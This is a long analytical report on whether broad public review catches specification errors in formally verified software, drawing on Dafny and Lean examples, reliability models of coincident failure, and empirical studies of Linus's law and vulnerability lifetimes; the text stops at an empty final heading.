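# Does broad public review catch specification errors in formally verified systems?

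## Specifications, proofs and the case for public review

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification, a written statement of what the system should do. A proof covers every input the specification describes, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, file systems and network services this way, and AI systems now write such proofs too. However, a proof cannot show that the specification describes what people wanted. People have to check that by reading the specification, and because a few readers can miss errors, one common proposal is to publish it so that anyone can look for them.

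A verified system has three parts. The implementation is the code that runs. The specification states, in a formal language with exact rules, what the code must do. The proof is an argument that every possible run of the code meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step of the argument and accepts or rejects it. Many projects write their proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which includes a checker. Others use a language such as Dafny, whose verifier fills in many of the small steps automatically. MIT's *Lecture 15* (2026), from a course on distributed systems, labels the specification and the checker "trusted" and the proof "untrusted". The proof can be untrusted because the checker rejects a bad argument whoever or whatever wrote it, but no similar check rejects a bad specification.

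### What a proof leaves to trust

Verification researchers use the term trusted computing base for everything that must be correct for a proof to be meaningful. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes the specification, the verification tools, and the underlying libraries, operating system and hardware. It divides the specification into the properties the system must have and the assumptions the proof makes about the system's environment, such as the network and the file system.

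The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, publish their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume without proof that about 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as their model predicts. They also assume that the proof checker is correct, but advise readers to worry about the other assumptions first because those are much likelier sources of trouble. Elsewhere they warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

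### A sorting routine

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, a framework for testing specifications, illustrate the gap with a routine that should put a list of whole numbers in ascending order. In Dafny a first attempt might look like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |b| - 1 ==> b[i] <= b[i + 1]
{
  return [];
}
```

The routine takes a list *a* and returns a list *b*. The line that starts with "ensures" is the specification. It requires that, at every position *i* except the last, the number in *b* is no larger than the number after it. The part between the braces is the implementation, which only returns an empty list.

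The verifier accepts the program as correct. An empty list has length 0, so the condition applies only to positions *i* that are at least 0 and less than −1, and no such position exists to violate it. A routine that returned [1, 42, 100] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2] would also meet the specification. The author intended the output to be a rearrangement of the input but never wrote that down.

The repair is a second condition:

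```
  ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does, so the new line requires each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. The repetition is easy to lose. F*'s *Case Study*, a worked quicksort in the tutorial for another verification language, has a version that requires only order and the same members. Under that version a program may turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. A stronger version in F*'s tutorial counts occurrences. With both conditions in place, every list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output. (The routine could still take a year to produce it; neither condition limits running time.)

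Suppose the author writes "a == b" in place of the multiset line. The output must then be both sorted and identical to the input at every position, which is impossible for [2, 1]. This specification is too strong. The proof fails without showing whether the fault is in the code, the proof or the specification, so the developer has to check all three.

Even people who know the example well make mistakes with it. The listing in *IronSpec* declares the result under one name but takes its length under another, an error that Dafny would reject at once. Sullivan writes in course notes on Lean that an empty list would meet the same-elements condition on its own, which is false for any non-empty input. It takes a reader to catch that second error, because it is a wrong claim about what the condition means.

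Real theorems have the same kind of gap. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Two routines that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it does not by itself show that the library compresses anything. The library has further theorems about the compression format.

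### Kinds of error

A specification error is a difference between what a specification requires or assumes and what its authors or users intended. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares a specification to a contract, in which one can say something one did not mean, mean something one did not say, or fail to think of everything. For judging evidence a finer sorting is useful:

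- A specification is too weak if it allows behaviour that nobody wanted, as the order-only version allows the empty list.
- It is too strong if it forbids behaviour that people did want, as "a == b" forbids any actual sorting.
- It is vacuous if it is true only because its conditions can never be met, like a guarantee about lists of negative length.
- It is wrong about the environment if the proof rests on a false assumption about hardware, network, attacker or users. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give the example of row-hammer attacks, which alter memory cells that the program never wrote to, while the proof assumes that only a write can change a cell.

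These kinds of specification error overlap. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found that attackers could have spent the same funds twice through its verified smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). Part of the specification was vacuous, according to Goldweber and colleagues, and this made the whole specification too weak.

Specification errors also differ in how they come to light. If a specification demands an output that no program can produce, the proof fails, so somebody usually notices. The other errors let the proof succeed, as does too strong a restriction on the input. For example, if the author had required *a* to be sorted already, a routine that returned it unchanged would pass. By the time a developer announces a finished proof, the remaining errors are mostly ones that the proof could not expose, and public readers have to find them.

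Specification errors are distinct from implementation bugs and from faults in the trusted computing base. An implementation bug is code that fails to do what a correct specification requires, and a sound proof rules out such bugs in the code it covers. The lean-zip post describes how its author set an AI agent to attack that library with over 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification, and a memory fault in Lean's own runtime, which belongs to the trusted computing base. The crash counts as a specification error only if lean-zip's authors meant their guarantees to cover archives.

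The second fault is an error in the proof checker. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in number theory, made with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement three days later and reported the error. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that a separately written checker did not have this error, though it had had a different one. Independent checkers therefore give some protection against each other's errors, but they cannot detect whether a theorem differs from the one its author intended.

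### The argument for many readers

The best reason to expect public review to work on specifications is that they are short. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified two distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. The top-level specification is 85 lines for the first, a library that keeps copies of a service in sync, and 34 lines for the second, a data store. *IronFleet* calls both "easy to inspect for correctness" and says "a skeptic can study the spec" to learn what the system does. The whole project has 1,400 lines of specification, 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof, so a reviewer who trusts the checker can skip about 44,000 lines. The two top-level figures slightly understate how much a reviewer must read, since they cover only 119 of the 1,400 trusted lines. The rest include 591 lines on the interface to the operating system,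 where an error can also undo the guarantee.

Readers also need not trust the author, which is an old ideal in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out a principle of open design, quoted in Shostack's *Friday Star Wars*. Under this principle, many reviewers may examine a mechanism that does not depend on secrecy, and any sceptical user may check that it is adequate. Machine-checked proof takes the ideal further. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a procedure in which a trusted party writes only the theorem statements, and anyone, even an adversary, may supply the proofs. A tool confirms that the statements match exactly and runs the proofs through several independent checkers. The procedure is meant to handle both malicious proofs and unreviewed AI-generated ones, which the manual puts in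 the same category. The manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that the procedure cannot remove.

That division of labour appeals to people who expect AI to write most code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review the code. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) similarly argues that formalisation in mathematics reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem. If so, people should use their limited reviewing time to check the statement.

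A third advantage is that different readers know different things. Fonseca and colleagues found that the algorithm in Chapar, a verified data store, assumed a reliable network, while its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A network engineer might well spot that sooner than a logician would. Similarly, a hardware specialist knows about row-hammer, and a proof expert may not. Wide readership looks most promising for checking environment assumptions, because they draw on so many fields that no small team is likely to know them all.

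Even a short specification can take a long time to understand. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told colleagues he needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Participants in a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, listed how to make specifications readable as an open question.

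### Linus's law and its four steps

The general claim that many readers find errors goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote about the development of the Linux operating system in *Release Early, Release Often*. Raymond argued that given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", "almost every problem will ..." His shorter version became famous: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

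Torvalds amended the claim, telling Raymond that the person who understands and fixes a problem is often not the one who first notices it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge." The Lean episode fits this description, since Kumar published the false proof, Gopinathan isolated the cause and the developers fixed it.

Raymond's explanation of why Linus's law ("given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow") works has little to do with reading. He argues that more users find more bugs because each of them stresses the program in a different way. Linux users, for example, complained when the kernel crashed. A specification doesn't run, so unless somebody builds tests for it, a reader has only the text and an idea of what it ought to require. The law therefore applies to specifications by analogy at best.

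A 2006 post on Microsoft's security blog pointed out that Raymond's original wording never mentions visual inspection. It also objected that being able to inspect code does not mean anyone does. Microsoft had a commercial interest in belittling open-source software, but the objection does not depend on who made it.

Public review removes an error from a specification only if someone publishes the specification, a competent person reads it, that reader notices the error, and people then report and fix it. Each step can fail even when the others go well. A specification may sit online for years unread, and the people who inspected Notional's specification missed its error. The last step can be very fast, as the one-hour repair to Lean showed, but a fast repair doesn't indicate how long an error can remain before someone reads the specification.

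Evidence about public review therefore counts for or against the step it tests. An experiment that gives people a faulty specification and records what they find tests only the third step, since the experimenters have supplied the readers. Counts of reported vulnerabilities in popular software combine the effects of all four steps. An old error in a published specification could mean that nobody looked or that everybody who looked missed it, and these two failures have quite different remedies.

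## How detection grows with the number of reviewers

Suppose that a published specification contains an error and that n people read it. Each reader notices the error with probability p, and one reader's success or failure has no bearing on another's. Each reader then misses the error with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reader finds it is

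1 − (1 − p)^n

This formula is the most favourable mathematical case for Linus's law. If p is 0.1, 22 readers have a 90% chance of finding the error and 44 have a 99% chance. For any p above zero, enough readers make detection almost certain.

### When some errors are harder to see

The formula describes a single error, but some errors are harder to notice than others. Most readers who check a sorting specification line by line would notice a reversed inequality sign, but few would notice a missing assumption about memory hardware. As an illustration with invented values, suppose that 70% of the errors in a collection of specifications are easy, with p = 0.2, and 30% are hard, with p = 0.002. The average p is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.1406. The table compares the share of errors that readers would find with the share the formula gives for the average p.

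| Readers | Easy errors found | Hard errors found | All errors found | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 2% | 63% | 78% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 10% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Going from ten readers to fifty raises the share of errors found by only ten percentage points, because the first ten readers find most of the easy ones. The first reader has a 14% chance of seeing an error, but this average overstates later readers' chances because each miss makes it more likely that the error is a hard one. After ten readers have missed an error, there is an 80% chance that it is hard, and the eleventh reader has about a 4% chance of seeing it. After fifty misses, the next reader's chance is 0.2%.

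Authors and their colleagues usually read a specification before they publish it, so public review covers only the later part of this curve. If ten colleagues have already read the specifications in the example, fifty members of the public with the same abilities will find only about 28% of the remaining errors.

### Models of coincident failure

Reliability engineers worked out the general theory while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output when the programs disagree. (Cheap AI-written code has recently revived interest in the technique, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).) Voting helps only if the programs rarely fail together. Engineers had often assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

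Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that does not follow. For each input x they define θ(x), the proportion of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

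Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. They give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they share the same condition.

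The effect can be much larger with software. In one hypothetical population of programs, the average chance of failure is 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the chance of failure below one in a billion. With a plausible spread of difficulty, reaching that level would take seventeen programs.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same algebra to people looking for faults in a single program. Here θ(i) is the chance that a reviewer misses fault i. Again, repeating one method of review leaves more faults behind than assuming independence would suggest, unless all faults are equally hard to find. In the example above, the gap is tiny for two readers, who jointly miss 74.7% of errors, compared with 73.9% under independence. Fifty readers jointly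 miss 27%, compared with 0.05% under independence.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already extended the theory to teams that use different methods. For methods A and B the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the cases that are hard for A are mostly easy for B, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues say negative covariance may be rare for separately written programs but consider it more plausible for fault finding.

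Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea on data from an experiment with railway-signalling software. Two programs each contained eight planted faults. To find them, 27 students checked the code and 36 ran tests. One fault was missed by 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. From such rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected and two testers 30.6%. One of each would leave 18.9%, although testers did worse than checkers on their own. The figure for the mixed pair would have been 20.6% if the two methods missed faults independently. It was lower because the faults that checkers often missed tended to be ones that testers missed less often. This negative covariance came entirely from one of the two programs, but the mixed pair did best on both.

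### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program was part of an anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

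Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and they found no shared fault that came from a flaw in the specification.

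Programmers made the same mistakes despite working at different universities and having different levels of experience. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of them. The experiment covers one small problem, and most participants had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, so the factor of ten may not apply to other work. The basic finding that programs do not fail independently has held up better. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), treats the assumption of independent failure as untenable.

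In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. They never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they note the contrast with Knight and Leveson. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is transforming its internal representation of a program, and different teams design these representations very differently. A mistake in one design may have no counterpart in another, whereas everyone who wrote Knight and Leveson's launch program worked with the same geometry.

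The choice of tests probably contributed too. Csmith avoids programs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, and Yang and colleagues aimed it at the compilers' internal transformations more than at the finer points of the standard. It therefore seldom tests cases where several teams might misread the same sentence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the compilers' outputs would not reveal a mistake they all made.

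### Why specifications invite shared blind spots

People who read a specification are more like Knight and Leveson's programmers than like compiler teams. They all start from the same document and judge it directly, without a separately designed system in between. In the sorting example of the previous section, the line about order is correct, but readers have to think of the missing rearrangement condition unprompted. The name "Sort" may even discourage them from looking for missing conditions, since it suggests that the author has already dealt with sorting.

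Few people can read Isabelle or Dafny fluently, and many of them learned from the same textbooks and research groups. They are likely to know the standard mistakes in logic but to have similar gaps in other subjects, such as network protocols.

Readers can also share the same wrong ideas about the environment. Before researchers described row-hammer attacks, hardly any reader would have objected to the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it. For an error like that, p is close to zero for the whole population, so a thousand more readers make little difference. Once somebody publishes the attack, p rises for everyone who hears of it.

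Knight and Leveson also suggest that so many of the surviving faults may have been shared because testing had already removed the faults peculiar to one programmer. Private review could do the same to a specification before publication. This applies evidence about people who write programs to people who read specifications, and the two groups may differ. Still, a programmer who forgets a case when writing seems unlikely to notice that it is missing when reading.

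If readers share blind spots, the choice of readers can matter more than their number. In the worked example, a specialist with a 0.2 chance of seeing a given hard error is as likely to find it as about 111 ordinary readers together. If ten of the fifty readers have the two probabilities reversed, so that they are good at the hard errors and poor at the easy ones, the fifty together find 97% of all errors, slightly more than a thousand ordinary readers would. The calculation assumes that all the hard errors fall within one specialism and that the specialists take part. The organiser would also have to guess which specialism to invite.

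### Estimating the errors that remain

It would help to know how many errors a review has left behind. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. In a review, the errors that one reader finds are the first catch and those that another finds are the second. If the readers find n1 and n2 errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

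N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one reader finds 20 errors and another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader has found half of the errors that the first reader found. If the second reader has also found half of all the errors, the total is 15 / 0.5 = 30. Together the two have found 25 different errors, so five remain.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the second reader is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reader found it. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the estimate from a table of the errors found by both readers, only the first, only the second, and neither. If the readers find errors independently, the number that neither found is the product of the two "only" counts divided by the number both found, here 10 × 5 / 10 = 5. If the readers tend to notice the same things, this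 result must be multiplied by an odds ratio greater than 1. With an odds ratio of 4, 20 errors remain instead of 5. The readers' lists are the same in either case, so the two readers cannot tell from them which number is right.

In the worked example, two readers would each find about 141 of the 1,000 errors and have about 28 in common, which gives an estimate of 706 errors in all. That is close to the count of the 700 easy errors alone, because the readers seldom find the 300 hard ones. When readers have complementary skills, they find few of the same errors, and the estimate is too high.

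Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects in a document with the known number. Software professionals at NASA had read requirements documents written in ordinary language, each with 15 to 29 defects. Briand and colleagues applied six versions of the method to every possible team of these readers. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four readers. The version they recommend allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three readers its typical estimate was still 27% too low. A low estimate from a few similar reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a specification is nearly free of errors.

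### Does openness help attackers as much as defenders?

This section has so far assumed that every reader reports what they find. Attackers can also read a published specification, and they have reason to keep quiet. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument starts from the common result that testers of large programs find the frequent bugs first and then progressively rarer ones. After t hours of testing, the remaining failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours then achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved with the source open, which would leave a failure rate of roughly λK/t. But attackers also work λ times more slowly, so the two factors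 cancel and attackers succeed at a rate of roughly K/t whether the source is open or closed.

Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists what this requires. There must be enough bugs for the statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, people must find them at random, and developers must fix them at once. Anderson compares the result to theorems in economics that identify which real-world departures matter, and gives many examples of such departures:

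- Vendors delay repairs. One spent the whole of a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame.
- Volunteers test what interests them. An enemy government can concentrate on a dull component, such as a smartcard driver, that hardly anyone else examines.
- Defenders may leave the work to each other, so that the total effort is too small.
- Bugs can be correlated. Banks had used certain cryptographic processors for about twenty years with little outside attention. Soon after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others found many more.

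A large number of rare bugs also favours attackers. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug, and finding any one of them takes about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, and so has only a 0.1% chance of removing the one the attacker uses.

Specifications depart from the ideal conditions because a short one may contain too few errors for the K/t rule, and because readers with the same training do not find errors at random. Anderson's symmetry therefore cannot settle whether publishing a specification helps its defenders or its attackers more.

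## Statistical tests of Linus's law

If Linus's law holds, code that more people work on should have fewer flaws left. Researchers can test this on open-source projects, because version-control systems record the author and date of each change, called a commit, and public databases list vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. They have mostly found either more flaws in code that more people worked on or no difference. However, their measures of attention are crude, and popular or difficult code tends to attract both more people and more bug reports.

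### Files that many people edit

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. For each file, they counted the developers who had changed it before release and checked whether anyone reported a vulnerability in it afterwards. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a reported vulnerability as files that fewer developers had changed. Meneely and Williams took this as a sign that "too many cooks in the kitchen" can harm security.

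They also found more vulnerabilities in files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers. They take this as evidence for Linus's law, because groups that do not work together cannot combine their perspectives. But one could equally argue that the result counts against the law, because two separate groups bring more varied perspectives to a file than one group does.

In 2010, Meneely and Williams added the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as the rest. Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the underlying figures:

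| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average editors, vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average editors, other files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |

The Linux result rests on few files. Of those with nine or more editors, 44.4% had a known vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the others, but they accounted for only 9.5% of all vulnerable files. These figures imply that about 60 of the more than 10,000 files had nine or more editors.

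### Why editors are a poor measure of scrutiny

The logs in these studies record who changed a file but not who examined it. The studies therefore miss people who read a file closely and found nothing wrong, and they count anyone who changed a line as a reviewer, even if that person didn't look at the rest of the file.

Each change can also introduce a flaw. Vulnerable files in the Linux data had gone through an average of 14.2 commits, compared with 4.0 for other files. *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 commits that contributed to them. These commits changed more than twice as much code as others, and commits by authors new to the code were twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability. A file with many editors has usually been changed by many people who were new to it.

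Difficult code can produce the same pattern even when review works well. In the following invented example, extra reviewers halve the risk in both simple and complex files, but complex files get most of the extra reviewers.

| | Few reviewers | Many reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 18 of 900 vulnerable (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Complex files | 40 of 100 (40%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All files | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |

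Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that reviewers triple the risk.

The vulnerability counts add another bias. A file counts as vulnerable only if somebody has found and reported a flaw in it, which is why Meneely calls the remaining files "neutral" and not safe. Attackers and security researchers have more reason to examine widely used code, so a well-examined file can have a worse record than one that nobody has examined. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025) make this point in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, a large analysis of PHP packages, and warn that a link between popularity and reported flaws may be little or no evidence of how secure the code is.

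Other results suggest that the number of editors matters little by itself. Meneely describes a study in which Weyuker and colleagues tried to predict which files of a large industrial system would have the most faults. The top 20% of files in their ranking contained 83.9% of the faults when they used only measures of the code and its changes, and 84.9% when they added information about developers. A larger team can even be associated with better software. Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011), in *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality*, followed a Cisco networking product for five years. Quality tended to be better after periods when the team was larger or had grown steadily, and worse after periods of accelerating growth.

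### Counting reviewers instead of editors

Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, came closer to measuring scrutiny. They analysed 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 commits and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have a vulnerability, even after adjusting for file size. Files whose reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities were less likely to have one.

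Adjusting for size does not rule out confounding by difficulty, because developers may call in more reviewers when a short change looks risky. The study also counts only the flaws that reviewers missed, so a file in which they caught nine flaws and missed a tenth is classed as vulnerable.

The result about experience is harder to dismiss, because a project would presumably send its security experts to the riskiest files, which should make their record look worse than it is. However, the experts may have gained their experience by repairing the same files they later reviewed, leaving fewer flaws in those files. The result also fits the calculation in the previous section, in which one suitable specialist was as useful as about a hundred ordinary readers.

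In *Linus's Law* (2019), Favato, Ishitani and colleagues counted flaws with static analysis tools instead of relying on bug reports. These tools scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers tended to have more flaws. Across almost a hundred Python projects, the number of flaws did not correlate with the number of forks, which are copies people make to work on the code separately. Favato and colleagues report no evidence for Linus's law. Their method has its own weaknesses, because people can fork a project without reading it and the tools find only the kinds of flaw that a program can recognise.

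One comparison does support the law. Amit and Feitelson (2020) compared the share of bug-fixing commits in popular and less popular projects from the same organisation, and found that it was 27% higher in Google's popular projects. Google is unlikely to hold its most popular projects to lower standards, so the extra fixes probably mean that people find more of the bugs. People may find these bugs mainly by using the software, though, which is how Raymond expected the law to work.

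### How long vulnerabilities last

If many readers exposed flaws quickly, vulnerabilities in well-known open-source code should be short-lived. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in eleven projects lasted, from the commit that introduced each one to the commit that fixed it. They took the starting dates for 1,171 from manually curated records and estimated the rest with a method that is unreliable for a single vulnerability but adequate for averages.

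The average lifetime was about 1,500 days, or just over four years. It was 758 days in Chromium, 1,733 in the Linux kernel, 2,602 in the encryption library OpenSSL and 3,169 in Tcpdump, a tool for monitoring network traffic. Lifetimes also depend heavily on how old the code is, so these figures can't be used to rank the projects by how well people review them.

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of discovery were the same every day. Under that distribution, a vulnerability that has already survived four years will survive another four on average. This appears to conflict with the previous section, where each further miss made it more likely that an error was hard to find. But the hardest vulnerabilities to find may be missing from the data, because the data include only those that have been found, and no vulnerability can be older than its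 code.

Average lifetimes have also grown. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an increase of about 43 days per year. In *Open Source, Open Threats*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) analysed 31,267 reports from 14,675 packages between 2017 and January 2025 and found that the average lifespan rose by 85% (their introduction gives 95%). A rise could be a sign of improvement, since a project that stopped adding flaws would have only old ones left to fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider this unlikely for their projects, because the distribution kept its shape while its average grew.

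Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, gives a closer view of one project in *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*. By early 2015 curl had had 30 recorded vulnerabilities in 16 years. Each had been in the code for an average of 2,100 days and had survived about 30 releases. Stenberg says that all of them were "pretty obvious once you spot them" and would not have taken a reviewer long to understand. In general, people did not find them by reading. Somebody ran into a problem, looked for the cause and came across the vulnerability. (Stenberg inferred this from the reports and did not ask the people who sent them.)

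On average, the project published a flaw 19 days after someone reported it, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed it. Repairs are slower elsewhere. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) covers 3,518 known vulnerabilities in 1,411 Java libraries. Of these, 9.7% were still present in the latest release and had existed for more than eleven years on average. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of Python packages in which developers fixed about 41% of vulnerabilities only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. More readers would not have sped up these repairs, since people already knew about the flaws.

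Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no sign that automated testing had shortened lifetimes either. They had expected fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, to do so for memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux after about 2016. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known dates were in Linux's USB drivers, and each lasted about 13 years before a fuzzer found it. The same fuzzer has led to more than 3,000 bug fixes in Linux, but most of those bugs never received an official vulnerability number and so do not appear in the statistics.

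### What paid bug hunters add

In a bug-bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities, and the records show who found what. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne and concluded that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so finding more requires new people.

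In Maillart and colleagues' model, a researcher has a fixed chance, β, of finding another bug after each discovery. The average number of finds per researcher, including the first, is then 1 / (1 − β), or five if β is 0.8. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each researcher has particular skills and habits, which expose some bugs and leave others for people who work differently.

The number of bugs found grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers who enrolled. This is the best statistical support for Linus's law in any of these studies, although the correlation may exist partly because programmes with many easy bugs are likely to attract more researchers.

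Researchers' attention also fades after a programme launches. They found most bugs within weeks, after which the weekly rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that pace, the rate in week 50 is about 40% of the rate in week 5. Later bugs paid better on average, but not by enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one, so researchers moved on to newer programmes. The people best able to find the remaining bugs therefore leave as those bugs become harder to find. A few programmes did not follow this pattern, including Twitter's, which had an almost constant rate of discovery.

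### Glass's limit of two to four reviewers

In *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), Robert Glass calls Linus's law a fallacy. He cites research showing that the number of bugs found does not grow in proportion to the number of reviewers. On this account, the maximum useful number of reviewers is between two and four, and additional reviewers find bugs at a much lower rate.

Whether the limit applies depends on how hard the errors are to see. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing an error, four reviewers find 94% of errors, and a fifth adds only three percentage points. If the chance is 10%, four reviewers find 34%, and a fifth adds 6.6 points, about two-thirds of what the first contributed. Glass's figure is therefore plausible for errors that a competent reviewer will often notice, or for reviewers who all notice the same things. There is little reason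 to stop at four when the remaining errors are hard to see and the next reviewer has different expertise. A company that employs its reviewers must also decide whether a fifth is worth the salary, while volunteers who review a published specification cost its author very little.

The bounty results do not directly contradict Glass. Bug hunters can each test a running system in their own way, so their findings probably overlap less than those of people who inspect the same document.

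### From code to specifications

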